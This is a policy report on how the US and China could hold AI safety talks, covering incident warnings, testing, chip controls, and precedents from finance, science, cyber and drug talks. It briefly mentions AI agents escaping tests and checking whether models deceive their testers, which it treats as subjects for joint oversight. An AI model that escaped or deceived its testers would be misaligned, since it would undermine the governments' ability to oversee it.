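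The narrowing gap between the two countries' models strengthens both the case for sharing testing methods and the case against it. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence in October put the top Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year. Americans have more reason to care whether Chinese developers test well, because a failure in a stronger model can do more harm. But a leak that helps a rival catch up does more damage when the gap is small. The case for sharing is convincing for general procedures and much less so for test questions on hacking and biology, which should stay out of the exchange.

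Neither side could be sure that the other's developers follow the procedures they describe. This matters little in a first exchange, since nobody has promised anything yet, but it would matter a great deal if the two governments later agreed on a minimum set of tests.

### Nuclear and other military decisions

Both countries would be better protected against a war started by a software error. Huxiu retells a CNN story about a near miss in spring 2026. American special operations analysts used a chatbot to examine intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it didn't know of the matter.

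If the story is right, people were involved at every stage, and most of them acted on the mistake. The operation would have satisfied a rule that only requires "a human being involved", the wording Bessent used after Shenzhen. A better rule would cover how officers check a system's output. To negotiate such a rule, each military would have to describe procedures it normally keeps secret, and the other side could hardly verify that they were followed in a crisis.

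The two sides can build on the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions. But the Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team have no authority over military procedures, so they should leave the details to military officers.

### Copying of models, and chips

Distillation means training a model on the answers of another, usually more advanced, model. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models, according to Huxiu. China's Foreign Ministry rejected the charge the next day. A promise to stop would help American developers but give Chinese developers very little in return. To prove a case, an American company would have to reveal how it spots suspicious customers, and the evidence would still be easy to dispute. The two sides share a smaller interest, since neither wants criminals to steal a powerful model.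 Theft by outsiders could go on the list of incidents that deserve a warning.

China wants the United States to loosen its chip controls, and according to Roytburg this was one of Xi's main aims for the September visit. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) reports that Trade Representative Greer said controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI talks. Discussing chips could weaken a policy the United States wants to keep, and American officials would have to explain what they think Chinese buyers would do with the chips. China would have to reveal how much it still needs American chips.

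Chip sales are the easiest item on this list to verify, because governments can count licences and shipments. Rented computing power in foreign data centres, which the American rules of November also restrict, is harder to trace. An item can be easy to verify and still be wrong for the AI Dialogue, as chip sales are. But the planners should give the Chinese somewhere else to raise the complaint. If the Americans refuse to discuss chips, the Chinese may bring them up in the middle of a session on testing, as they did in Geneva. Adding a line to the agenda that refers chips to the trade negotiators would take little effort.

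### Where the experts disagree

Most of the American and Chinese specialists quoted here want the two governments to talk about incidents, and several also want them to discuss loss of control. They differ on how to begin. In its commentary, 玉渊谭天 calls for firm rules on which events each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua similarly asks for clear conditions for making contact. Chan would discuss cases first and add rules as the talks go on.

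The reason for the Chinese preference is that if one government alone decides what counts as a reportable incident, it can use its definition to demand information from the other, a danger that Huxiu also raises. But officials who have met only once will struggle to write a good definition in the abstract. They would probably do better after working through four or five real cases, as long as both sides pick the cases.

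Another disagreement is over who else should take part. The third direction in the 玉渊谭天 list is a wider framework for AI that gives more countries a say. Two days before the September summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested a more modest expansion. He told the same Chinese account that federal cooperation may be slow and that California could go first. California could explain how it regulates the AI companies based there, but it can't speak for American security agencies.

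James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, objects to treating any of this as arms control. In the October discussion he said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would work instead on standards, principles and guidelines. That fits the items above, since nobody could yet verify most of the promises one would want in a treaty.

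### Who has to be in the room

The table shows one way to divide the items and lists the people each would need. The Treasury Secretary and the vice premier don't have to attend every session, but their staff should, so somebody can take a proposal to the leaders.

| Item | Where to discuss it | Americans needed | Chinese needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | AI Dialogue, from the next meeting | Model testers, cyber defence officials | Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
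| Criminal and terrorist misuse | AI Dialogue for general risks, police channels for cases | Biosecurity and cybercrime officials | Health and public security officials |
| Loss of control | AI Dialogue, from the next meeting | Model testers | Model testers, with a ministry official |
| Testing before release | AI Dialogue, procedures only | Model testers | Model testers, with a ministry official |
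| Military decisions | Military channels | Pentagon | Central Military Commission |
| Copying of models | Trade or law-enforcement channels | Commerce and Justice Departments | Commerce and public security ministries |
| Chip controls | Trade talks | Commerce Department, Trade Representative | Ministry of Commerce |

The American testers would come mainly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was set up to work with developers through voluntary agreements. Its staff can explain how a government tests a model, and what they say carries some weight because they are officials. Since 2025 the centre has also been responsible for assessing foreign rivals' AI systems, so Chinese visitors may wonder whether its staff are meeting them as fellow testers or gathering information for a report on DeepSeek.

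The nearest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. It is a network whose members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The members have plenty of technical skill, and some develop models. But the association isn't a regulator and can't make commitments on behalf of one.

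If only the two bodies met, American officials would be talking to Chinese researchers, some of whom work for developers. The researchers could describe their own institutions' work but not, as the Americans could, their government's practice. An official from the Cyberspace Administration or the industry ministry should therefore attend with the association's experts. Sun expects that AI communication will need several departments to coordinate, and wants the two governments to name the responsible ones. Beijing has not yet settled which departments those are, or at least has not made it public. Huxiu reported that when reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about the incident channel, it told them to ask the competent department.

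### Companies and unofficial experts

Companies hold most of the information about AI incidents. Their engineers have the logs of what a system did, which officials need to reconstruct an escape. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats. Altman and other AI executives attended the state dinner for Xi in September, so they already have access to politicians.

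Company executives would still be awkward members of a delegation. Roytburg points out that a few rich companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. A company with a closed model might argue for rules that hurt its open competitors. Executives may also hesitate to describe a failure in front of a foreign government and a rival firm. Several of the Chinese companies that know the most about frontier models are also ones that American agencies now accuse of copying.

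Each government could reasonably question its own companies before the meeting, under rules that protect trade secrets. An engineer could then join one session to explain a particular incident or test. Only officials would take part in the policy discussions.

Companies and researchers can take a larger part in unofficial meetings. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy opened talks on AI and international security in 2019, with scholars speaking first and officials listening, according to Huxiu. The first government dialogue came five years later. Chan at Brookings and Sun, Zhou and Xiao Qian at the Tsinghua centre are still supplying ideas for the official talks.

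Two publications give some evidence of how the ideas travel. On 24 September China Daily published Sun's proposal that the two governments clarify which incidents require notification. In early October the same question appeared in the 玉渊谭天 list for November, and the account had interviewed central participants in the unofficial talks and its contact near the negotiators. Specialists, state media and people close to the negotiations were therefore discussing the same question within about a week. This doesn't prove that Chinese officials took the idea from Sun, because anyone designing an alert system would ask which events it covers.

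Unofficial work is useful only if somebody carries the results to officials who want them. Chan thinks the official dialogue helps with this, even if it achieves little at first, because it signals that China's leaders approve of engaging on the subject. Experts could then prepare, for example, a comparison of Chinese and American terms for loss of control, which the delegations could correct at their next meeting.

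### Five tests for a channel

Once planners have an agenda item and a list of people, they can use five tests to compare the places where those people might meet. The tests cover most of what can go wrong.

1. Access to leaders: can someone in the channel get a decision from the president's office or the Chinese leadership within days?
2. Technical skill: do both delegations include people who can judge a technical answer and ask the next question?
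3. Regular meetings: do the participants know when they will meet again, so that they can promise to bring something?
4. Insulation from other disputes: would the meeting go ahead during a fight over tariffs or chips?
5. Legal freedom to act: may the participants lawfully share what the item requires?

Loss-of-control testing, for example, could be discussed in the AI Dialogue as it stood in New York, under Bessent and He Lifeng. The dialogue has excellent access to leaders, but its technical skill is unproven, since neither government has named a model tester among the participants. It had one further meeting scheduled, for November, and no published timetable after that. It is also poorly insulated from trade disputes, because the same officials negotiate tariffs. Officials can legally compare general testing methods, but a trade delegation may not know which technical details are safe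 to discuss.

The alternative is a direct meeting between the American testing centre and the Chinese association. It would bring much more technical skill and could probably continue through a dispute over soybeans, though perhaps not through one over chips. It would have weak access to leaders, especially on the Chinese side, and the two bodies would need to set their own schedule.

Both countries' laws limit what participants can share. American export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen, even in conversation, as an export, but they generally exempt published information. Chinese law requires companies to get official approval before sending certain kinds of data abroad. Testers who start with published methods avoid most of these problems.

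This item is best handled in both places. A small group of testers would meet on fixed dates and report to the AI Dialogue, with a ministry official on the Chinese side. As a first task, each country's testers could run the same published test on one of their own models, then describe to the group what went wrong with the test. Neither side would have to disclose its model's score.

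## Placing AI in the economic and trade talks

The AI Dialogue first met on the opening day of four days of talks that otherwise dealt with tariffs, coal and farm goods. An AI group that stayed in this channel would inherit the working habits trade negotiators have developed there since 2025.

### From a truce in Geneva to the eighth round

In April 2025 the United States and China raised their tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent. Negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May, and each side agreed to cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points, with part of the cut lasting only 90 days. The White House announced that the two countries would also establish "a mechanism to continue important discussions about trade and economics".

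The short truce set the schedule of these talks, because the negotiators had to meet again before it ran out. In August 2025 Trump extended it to 10 November (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs*, 2025). In October the two presidents agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea (China Briefing, *The Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026). In September 2026 the two sides extended it by two months.

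| Round | Place | Date | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geneva | May 2025 | First truce; agreement to keep talking |
| 2 | London | June 2025 | Plan for carrying out the Geneva terms |
| 3 | Stockholm | July 2025 | Longer truce |
| 4 | Madrid | September 2025 | Outline of a deal on TikTok |
| 5 | Kuala Lumpur | October 2025 | Terms for the Busan summit |
| 6 | Paris | March 2026 | Preparation for Trump's visit to Beijing |
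| 7 | Seoul | May 2026 | Last preparation for the Beijing summit |
| 8 | New York and Washington | September 2026 | Terms for the Washington summit; first AI exchange |

That is about one round every ten weeks, but the gaps are uneven. Nearly five months passed between Kuala Lumpur and Paris, and four between Seoul and New York. The leads sometimes talk by video between rounds. In July 2026 He Lifeng complained to Bessent on a call about new American trade curbs, according to a Global Times headline.

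Since Kuala Lumpur, the rounds have mostly served to prepare summits. Officials below the leads work on figures and wording, the leads settle what they can, and the presidents approve the result and decide what is left. The Kuala Lumpur round ended four days before the Busan meeting. In 2026 the leads met in New York on a Sunday, and Xi was at the White House that Thursday. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) described the New York talks as preparation for agreements at the summit. After a summit, the officials meet again to review what the presidents approved and how far each side has carried it out.

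Through the economic and trade talks, the presidents agreed to Bessent's proposal for incident warnings within a week, which few other channels could have managed. But they approved the idea before their officials had worked out how it would operate, and the officials still have to do so.

### The two boards and the AI Dialogue

The May summit in Beijing produced two new bodies, the Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but few details about either. *Trade Deliverables from U.S.-China Summit*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, noted that the White House had not said when the boards would start work or which goods counted as non-sensitive. In late July the two countries' teams were still discussing the Board of Trade's structure, functions and operating model, according to Xinhua's *China, US maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements* (2026).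 China was also collecting views on the planned tariff cuts from companies, local governments and business associations, including those representing American-funded firms, and the United States was taking public comments.

After the September round, the Chinese Commerce Ministry placed both boards under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, in a statement carried by Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-US economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026). The Board of Trade manages tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The two economic teams are to discuss investment opportunities and barriers regularly at the Board of Investment. Bessent said in November that its subjects would include market access for American companies and more predictability for Chinese ones, The Straits Times reported. An AI company could bring an investment complaint to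 the Board of Investment, but neither board is an obvious place to discuss how to test a model.

The ministry's statement describes He and Bessent as establishing the AI Dialogue in their role as lead negotiators of the mechanism. The ministry therefore places the AI Dialogue in the trade channel, alongside the two boards, which the presidents' texts had left open.

The AI Dialogue has much less structure than the economic and trade bodies, and less even than the agricultural working group one level below them. The September statement named the Chinese Commerce Ministry and the Office of the US Trade Representative as co-chairs of the agricultural group, listed its subjects, brought in the relevant regulators from both countries and set a deadline of the end of 2026 for a first meeting. According to Xinhua's dates, the group met in Beijing five weeks before that deadline. The AI Dialogue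 received a deadline of the end of November but no chairs below the leads. The comparison isn't quite fair, because farm trade is an easier subject, but naming chairs at least makes it clear whose job it is to propose a date.

### The working groups of 2023

The Biden administration and Beijing had already put one technical and sensitive subject, the stability of banks, under their lead economic officials. On 22 September 2023, the US Treasury announced an Economic Working Group and a Financial Working Group, after Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen visited Beijing. The Treasury led both groups for the United States. For China, the Ministry of Finance led the economic group and the People's Bank of China, the central bank, led the financial one. The groups met at vice-minister level and reported to Yellen and He Lifeng.

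The economic group discussed growth, China's excess factory capacity and the debts of poor countries. The financial group brought in other financial regulators and covered banking, capital markets and money laundering. Both groups first met by video in late October 2023. The financial group met seven times in about fourteen months, including sessions in Beijing in January 2024, Washington in April, Shanghai in August and Nanjing in December. Its April meeting coincided with the spring gathering of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which senior financial officials from both countries attend anyway.

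Much of the useful work was technical. Regulators rehearsed how they would coordinate if a large bank failed in either country. They also compared their methods for testing how banks would cope with climate risks and operational failures. Such exercises can use a hypothetical bank, so neither side has to disclose a real bank's financial records.

At the Shanghai meeting on 15 and 16 August 2024, the Treasury and the People's Bank exchanged letters that gave each side a list of contacts at the other's financial authorities, for use during financial stress such as a market panic or a serious operational failure. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows why such a list is useful. The bank failed on a Friday, and American regulators spent the weekend containing the panic. Its half-owned joint venture in Shanghai had to reassure its own customers. A Chinese regulator with an urgent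 question that weekend would have needed to know which American official to call.

The two groups also met during disputes over chips. The United States tightened its limits on AI chips on 17 October 2023, and both groups held their first sessions about a week later. In early December 2024, Washington tightened its chip controls again, and Beijing responded by banning exports of several critical minerals to the United States. The financial group still met in Nanjing about two weeks later.

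An AI group could copy the division of labour, in which specialists run the meetings and two senior politicians receive the reports. It could also adapt the bank exercise by replacing the failing bank with an AI agent that has escaped from a test. The contact letters would need even less change. They take little work to write, and officials can exchange them before agreeing on a full set of rules for reporting incidents.

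An AI group, however, would have to spend its first meetings on groundwork that the financial group could mostly skip. Bank regulators from both countries had worked together for years in the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, two international bodies that deal with banking rules and financial stability, so they already shared many definitions. They also had the legal power at home to demand a bank's records. The two governments still lack shared definitions for AI, and the American testing centre has to rely on developers' goodwill.

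### Commercial complaints and export controls

In August 2023 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the Chinese Commerce Minister, Wang Wentao, created two more bodies. One of them, the commercial issues working group, brought together officials and company representatives to work on trade and investment problems. It was to meet twice a year at vice-minister level, and it met in Washington in April 2024 and in Tianjin that September.

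The second body was an information exchange on export control enforcement, which first met at the Chinese Commerce Ministry on 29 August 2023. American officials used it to explain how their controls worked, hoping to reduce misunderstandings. Raimondo said that the United States would not negotiate over national security. Chinese officials already understood the controls and wanted them removed, so they gained little from the explanations.

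A forum like this could still be useful to AI talks, because a chair could refer complaints about chips to it. The commercial group also offers a way to hear from AI companies without adding them to the delegation. Written consultation, which both governments used for the tariff cuts, is another way to hear from these companies.

### The case for and against this home

Supporters of keeping AI in the trade channel can point to Bessent and He's access to their presidents and their long working relationship. The two also have strong reasons to keep meeting, since companies in both countries want to know what tariffs they will pay. A stand-alone AI dialogue lacks that pressure, which may be one reason the 2024 version was so easy to drop. Analysts cited by CBS News after the September summit valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

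The most obvious objection is that trade negotiators do not know much about AI. Stanciuc names four principals at the New York talks: Bessent, Greer, He and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator. Bessent ran a hedge fund, and the other three made their careers in trade law, trade diplomacy and economic planning. None of them could be expected to judge whether a test for deceptive behaviour in a model works. This is a weakness of the September format, but the governments know how to fix it, since they put central bankers in the financial group and regulators in the agricultural one.

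A harder problem is that trade negotiators may come to treat a warning about an AI accident as a favour the other side has to repay, even though it has no price as traded goods do. They are used to equal exchanges, such as the September deal, which balances $30 billion of American goods against $30 billion of Chinese goods. They also add items to make a package more attractive. That month they included American coal in the tariff framework, which should help China import more of it in 2027 and 2028.

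The November 2025 deal shows how many issues these packages can cover. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that in return, among other concessions, the United States delayed until 10 November 2026 an export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms. So the two governments have already negotiated over American export controls in these talks.

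If China wants chips and the United States wants better safety testing, linking the two in one package might get more from both governments than separate talks would. An agreement on chip sales might even be the only thing that would persuade Beijing to accept inspections one day. But both countries need incident warnings most when relations are bad, which is when a package is likely to fall apart. Critics in Washington also have reason to worry that the United States will relax a chip control in return for a promise about AI that nobody can check. Officials could reasonably discuss ambitious packages at a summit, but they should keep warnings and basic technical exchanges out of them.

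### Can chip controls stay out?

The United States wanted a narrow conversation from the start. Four days before the New York round, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Greer said chip controls were outside the AI talks. No public Chinese account disputes this, and the September results contain no clause on chips. Public evidence suggests that chip controls and the AI talks stayed separate for one meeting.

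It is less clear whether China accepts this as a principle. On 12 November, a China Daily editorial supported AI cooperation but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting it while restricting high-tech exports to China. Because the paper is state-owned, the editorial probably reflects the official complaint, but it is not a reliable guide to what He Lifeng's team will say in a meeting.

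The American side also blurs the line. The chip restrictions that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November concern remote access to "American super intelligence technology", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Super intelligence is also the American name for the AI Dialogue, which makes it awkward to insist that the two are separate subjects. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day and called for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

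The agricultural group met in Beijing a week after the new restrictions came out, which is encouraging for the trade channel, though not clearly for AI. The financial group also continued through two rounds of chip controls. But soybeans and bank failures have little to do with chips, whereas a Chinese official can argue that chips determine who can build the AI systems under discussion. If the AI meeting due in November slipped, chips are one possible cause. Another is the presidents' trip to Shenzhen, which took up both leads' time.

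The separation will soon come under more pressure. The truce ends on 10 January 2027, and ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) predicted that the short extension would push technology restrictions, rare earths and tariffs into the next negotiations. American officials were already complaining then that China was falling short on rare-earth deliveries and some farm purchases. Bessent and He will negotiate these issues while also leading the AI Dialogue.

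The two governments can probably keep chips off the agenda of an AI meeting, but a leader angry about chips could still cancel it. The practical aim should be to make cancelling less tempting, and a leader would be less tempted to cancel a meeting of eight specialists than one between Bessent and He.

### How the channel does on the five tests

The table compares the AI Dialogue in its September form with a specialist group in the same channel.

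| Test | AI Dialogue in September 2026 | Specialist group under the same leads |
|---|---|---|
| Access to leaders | Strong: presidential agreement within a week | Strong, if the leads read its reports |
| Technical skill | Unproven: no model testers named | Good, if testers run the sessions |
| Regular meetings | Frequent rounds, but tied to truces and summits | Good, if the dates are fixed in advance |
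| Insulation from other disputes | Weak: the leads also negotiate tariffs | Moderate, judging by the financial group |
| Legal freedom to act | Enough for general views | Enough for published methods and invented cases |

A specialist group could fix most of the channel's weaknesses. The main doubt would be whether it could be insulated from trade disputes, because AI is much closer to the chip dispute than banking was. The trade channel therefore suits discussion of general risks, published incidents and testing procedures, but it would be unsuitable for anything that has to work when relations are at their worst, unless the people who staff it can act without waiting for the trade leads.

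### A possible AI working group

The two governments could create such a group with a mandate of about a page. Its members would compare procedures for testing models before release, review incidents that are already public and run one joint exercise a year. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the New York talks that the Americans would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The group could work out what kinds of information are safe to share before anyone asks the laboratories for it. The mandate should exclude tariffs, purchases and chip licences, and name the office on each side that takes complaints about those subjects. It should also commit both sides to holding scheduled meetings during trade disputes. Either side could break that commitment, but officials who wanted to keep talking could cite it.

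The financial group's rank would also suit the AI group. A senior Treasury official could chair for the United States, with staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation running the technical sessions. The center could supply the chair, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, and Chinese delegates would be tempted to lobby its staff about chips. China's chair should come from the Cyberspace Administration or the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, joined by testers from Chinese research institutes and someone from the Commerce Ministry. Eight people on each side would be enough. Companies could send written comments beforehand.

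Four meetings a year would be realistic, two in person and two by video. The financial group met slightly more often than that. The two sides should set the first year's dates before the truce ends on 10 January and hold the first meeting in February, whether or not the truce survives. At that meeting they could exchange contact letters and choose two published incidents to study. The exercise could wait until the third meeting, when the members know each other better.

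After each meeting, the co-chairs would send Bessent and He a two-page joint report. It would record what the specialists agreed on, where they disagreed and whether they needed a decision from the leads. The leads could settle most requests by video and save the rest for the round before the next summit. If a tariff dispute stopped the rounds, the co-chairs would still meet on their own schedule and send their reports through the embassies.

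## Placing AI in the science, cybercrime and law-enforcement channels

An AI working group under Bessent and He would still depend on two people who also negotiate tariffs. Scientists, police officers and cyber officials know more about research or crime than a trade delegation does. They have had their own channels, some much older than the trade talks, but only the police channels are busy now.

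### The science agreement of 1979

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries opened diplomatic relations. It was the first major agreement between the two governments. DeMarco (2024), in *From Collaboration to Controversy*, explains that science was politically safe while the relationship was fragile. Science is much less politically safe now.

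The agreement sets general rules and leaves the projects to individual agencies. The agencies have signed about 30 protocols and 40 other sub-agreements, in fields from farming and health to nuclear safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). A joint commission led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and China's Ministry of Science and Technology plans the work. It is supposed to meet every year, but the heads of the two lead agencies usually attend only every second year. DeMarco argues that the real bargaining takes place in the sub-agreements, because the scientists behind them want something specific.

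The agreement has produced better results than its current reputation suggests. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits the cooperation with a long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, and with flu surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine. But the Congressional Research Service notes that China reportedly withheld flu strains that American vaccine makers needed. In 2017, US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to joint projects, which China had commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States.

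The agreement has lapsed twice in the past decade, and both times the two governments backdated its renewal. It ended in October 2017, and they extended it three months later with effect from the day after it had ended (U.S. Department of State, *Scientific and Technological Cooperation*, 2018). It lapsed again in August 2024, and on 13 December they renewed it for five years from 27 August (Xinhua, *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years*, 2024).

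### Could AI safety research fit the renewed text?

American negotiators obtained three main changes in 2024, according to CSIS. The agreement now covers only government-to-government work in the hard sciences, whereas the earlier text also encouraged contacts between universities. Neither side may arbitrarily detain visiting researchers or stop them from leaving. A new annex deals with exchanging data on equal terms. American officials must also clear proposed collaborations within their own government, according to the law blog China IPR (2025).

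The State Department said the agreement covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies (ABC News, *US updates a science and technology pact with China*). An official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what it still covers. The Chinese magazine Beijing Review lists AI, semiconductors and quantum computing among the excluded subjects.

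An American reviewer who wanted to refuse a joint AI safety research project would have good grounds, because the White House's 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies included techniques for assessing AI systems and making them safer. Supporters could reasonably argue that checking whether a model deceives its testers is different from developing the model, but that argument would probably fail.

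The exclusion may depend more on American policy than on the text. CSIS's account of the changes describes no clause that names AI. If there is none, a later administration could approve a narrow AI project without renegotiating the text.

Standards and metrology (the science of measurement), which the sub-agreements already cover, would be the most promising place for AI work. The American measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its scientists could study, for example, how many times testers have to repeat a test before they can trust the result. Under the agreement, the findings would be public unless the two sides decided otherwise, which suits this kind of work.

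The project would still need support. CSIS described cooperation between the two governments as highly constrained even after they renewed the science agreement. In April 2025, China IPR noted press reports that the State Department would close the office responsible for science agreements. Congress is also wary. The House bill *H. R. 5245* (2024) would have required the State Department to notify Congress before any renewal. The agreement is in force until 2029, but neither government mentioned it among the results of the September 2026 summit.

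### What American law forbids

The best-known legal limit is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in 2011 and has kept renewing in its yearly spending laws. It bars NASA and, though this is less often mentioned, the White House science office from spending money on bilateral programmes or coordination with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically authorises it.

An activity is exempt if the agency, after consulting the FBI, certifies to Congress 30 days in advance that the activity carries no risk of passing on technology or data that matters to national or economic security. The agency must also certify that its staff won't knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

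The science office is the American lead for the 1979 agreement, so the amendment affects the joint commission. In May 2011 the office spent about $3,500 taking part in a dialogue with Chinese officials on innovation policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that this spending broke the law. Justice Department lawyers disagreed, arguing that Congress could not stop the president from choosing who conducts diplomacy. The same question would come up if Michael Kratsios or his staff joined the AI Dialogue.

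The amendment does not name the Commerce Department, so the government's model testers could meet Chinese researchers without a certificate. Other rules would limit what they did next:

- **Export controls.** In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which does some safety research, on its trade blacklist. Americans need a licence to send it controlled technology.
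- **Research funding.** The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars federal research money for scientists who take part in foreign talent programmes that the government considers malign. The National Institutes of Health has told its grant holders not to pass money to foreign collaborators, according to CSIS.
- **Chinese data law.** CSIS adds that working with data in China has become harder since the country's Data Security Law of 2021.

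The science agreement contains none of these limits, so rewriting it would not remove them. DeMarco writes that throughout the agreement's history, the scope for cooperation grew or shrank with American export rules while the text stayed the same. Unlike a workshop on published methods, a joint project with shared code, private data or paid staff would need legal review in both countries before it could start.

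### Cyber talks in 2013 and 2015

The cyber talks came closer to the AI problem than the science agreement does, because they dealt with secret capabilities and with attackers who are hard to identify. The two governments set up a cyber working group in 2013, led by the State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry. It first met that July.

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) recounts that this was the first time the United States had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial cyber espionage. China immediately suspended the working group, and it has used suspension as a political tool again elsewhere.

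The second attempt began under heavier pressure. In September 2015, while Washington was considering sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack, or knowingly help others hack, to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial gain, according to FireEye. The commitment did not cover ordinary spying, including on the other side's military and government.

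The presidents also agreed to hold a minister-level dialogue twice a year. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security led the US side, and the Chinese side included the police, the state security ministry and the internet regulator. Ministers were to review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. If a request stalled, officials could raise it over a hotline.

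This design was sensible because the ministers had something to check at each meeting even when they disagreed about who was hacking whom. The dialogue met three times under Obama. The Secretary of Homeland Security withdrew from the second round, in June 2016, because of the Orlando shootings, but China still sent senior leaders, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

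### Did the hacking stop?

FireEye, an American security company, made the best-known attempt to measure what happened. It tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese state interests, and counted a compromise whenever one of them entered a victim's network remotely. The cases came from break-ins its Mandiant unit had investigated, networks it monitored for clients and data its products collected.

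The analysts found 262 compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 affected American organisations. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent in two years and said it suggested that China was keeping its word.

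The count has some weaknesses. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, mostly those of its customers. Its analysts traced attacks to China through clues such as working hours and language settings, which an attacker can fake. The figures for the last few months are probably too low, because companies often discover a break-in long after it happens. In the cases Mandiant handled in 2015, the typical intruder went unnoticed for almost five months. But the decline was well under way before those last few months, so late discovery can't explain most of it.

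The 2015 agreement could not have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their commitment and shortly after China suspended the working group. FireEye suggested several other causes: the American indictments and the later threat of sanctions, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and Xi's reorganisation of the military, which brought its cyber units under tighter control. Xi's anti-corruption campaign may also have discouraged officers from hacking companies for private profit, and some groups may have become better at hiding.

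FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit in September 2015, and thought Chinese officials might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. The agreement may have helped to keep the numbers down afterwards, but nobody can separate its effect from that of other causes. In June 2016 a senior American official told Reuters that the government was not ready to say China was fully complying.

Later American findings were harsher. In November 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative reported that China was still stealing trade secrets through cyber intrusions. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals over a hacking campaign that had continued into 2018, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. These findings don't contradict FireEye's count, which ended in 2016, but they make it hard to call the commitment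 a lasting success.

FireEye's cases also show why it was hard to judge compliance. One group collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. Such data could help a commercial firm or an air force, and the commitment forbade only the commercial use. An agreement against stealing AI models would have the same problem, since a stolen model is useful to both companies and intelligence agencies.

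### The drug talks as a model

Drug cooperation gives the two governments more tangible results to count. China ended this cooperation in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. According to Brookings, it then deliberately neglected enforcement against its own traffickers for the next year and a half. Biden and Xi agreed to restart cooperation at Woodside in November 2023. The Counternarcotics Working Group began work in Beijing eleven weeks later, on 30 January 2024, well before the AI delegations first met.

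Its task was narrow. The White House (2024) listed four areas: coordinated police work, the chemicals and pill presses used to make drugs, the traffickers' money, and regular exchanges of information. The White House (2024) also reported that the head of the Chinese police's narcotics bureau led a delegation to a senior meeting that July, which included commerce and customs officials. The Americans brought drug agents, customs officers, Treasury officials and postal inspectors. Almost all the participants could act on the issue once they returned home.

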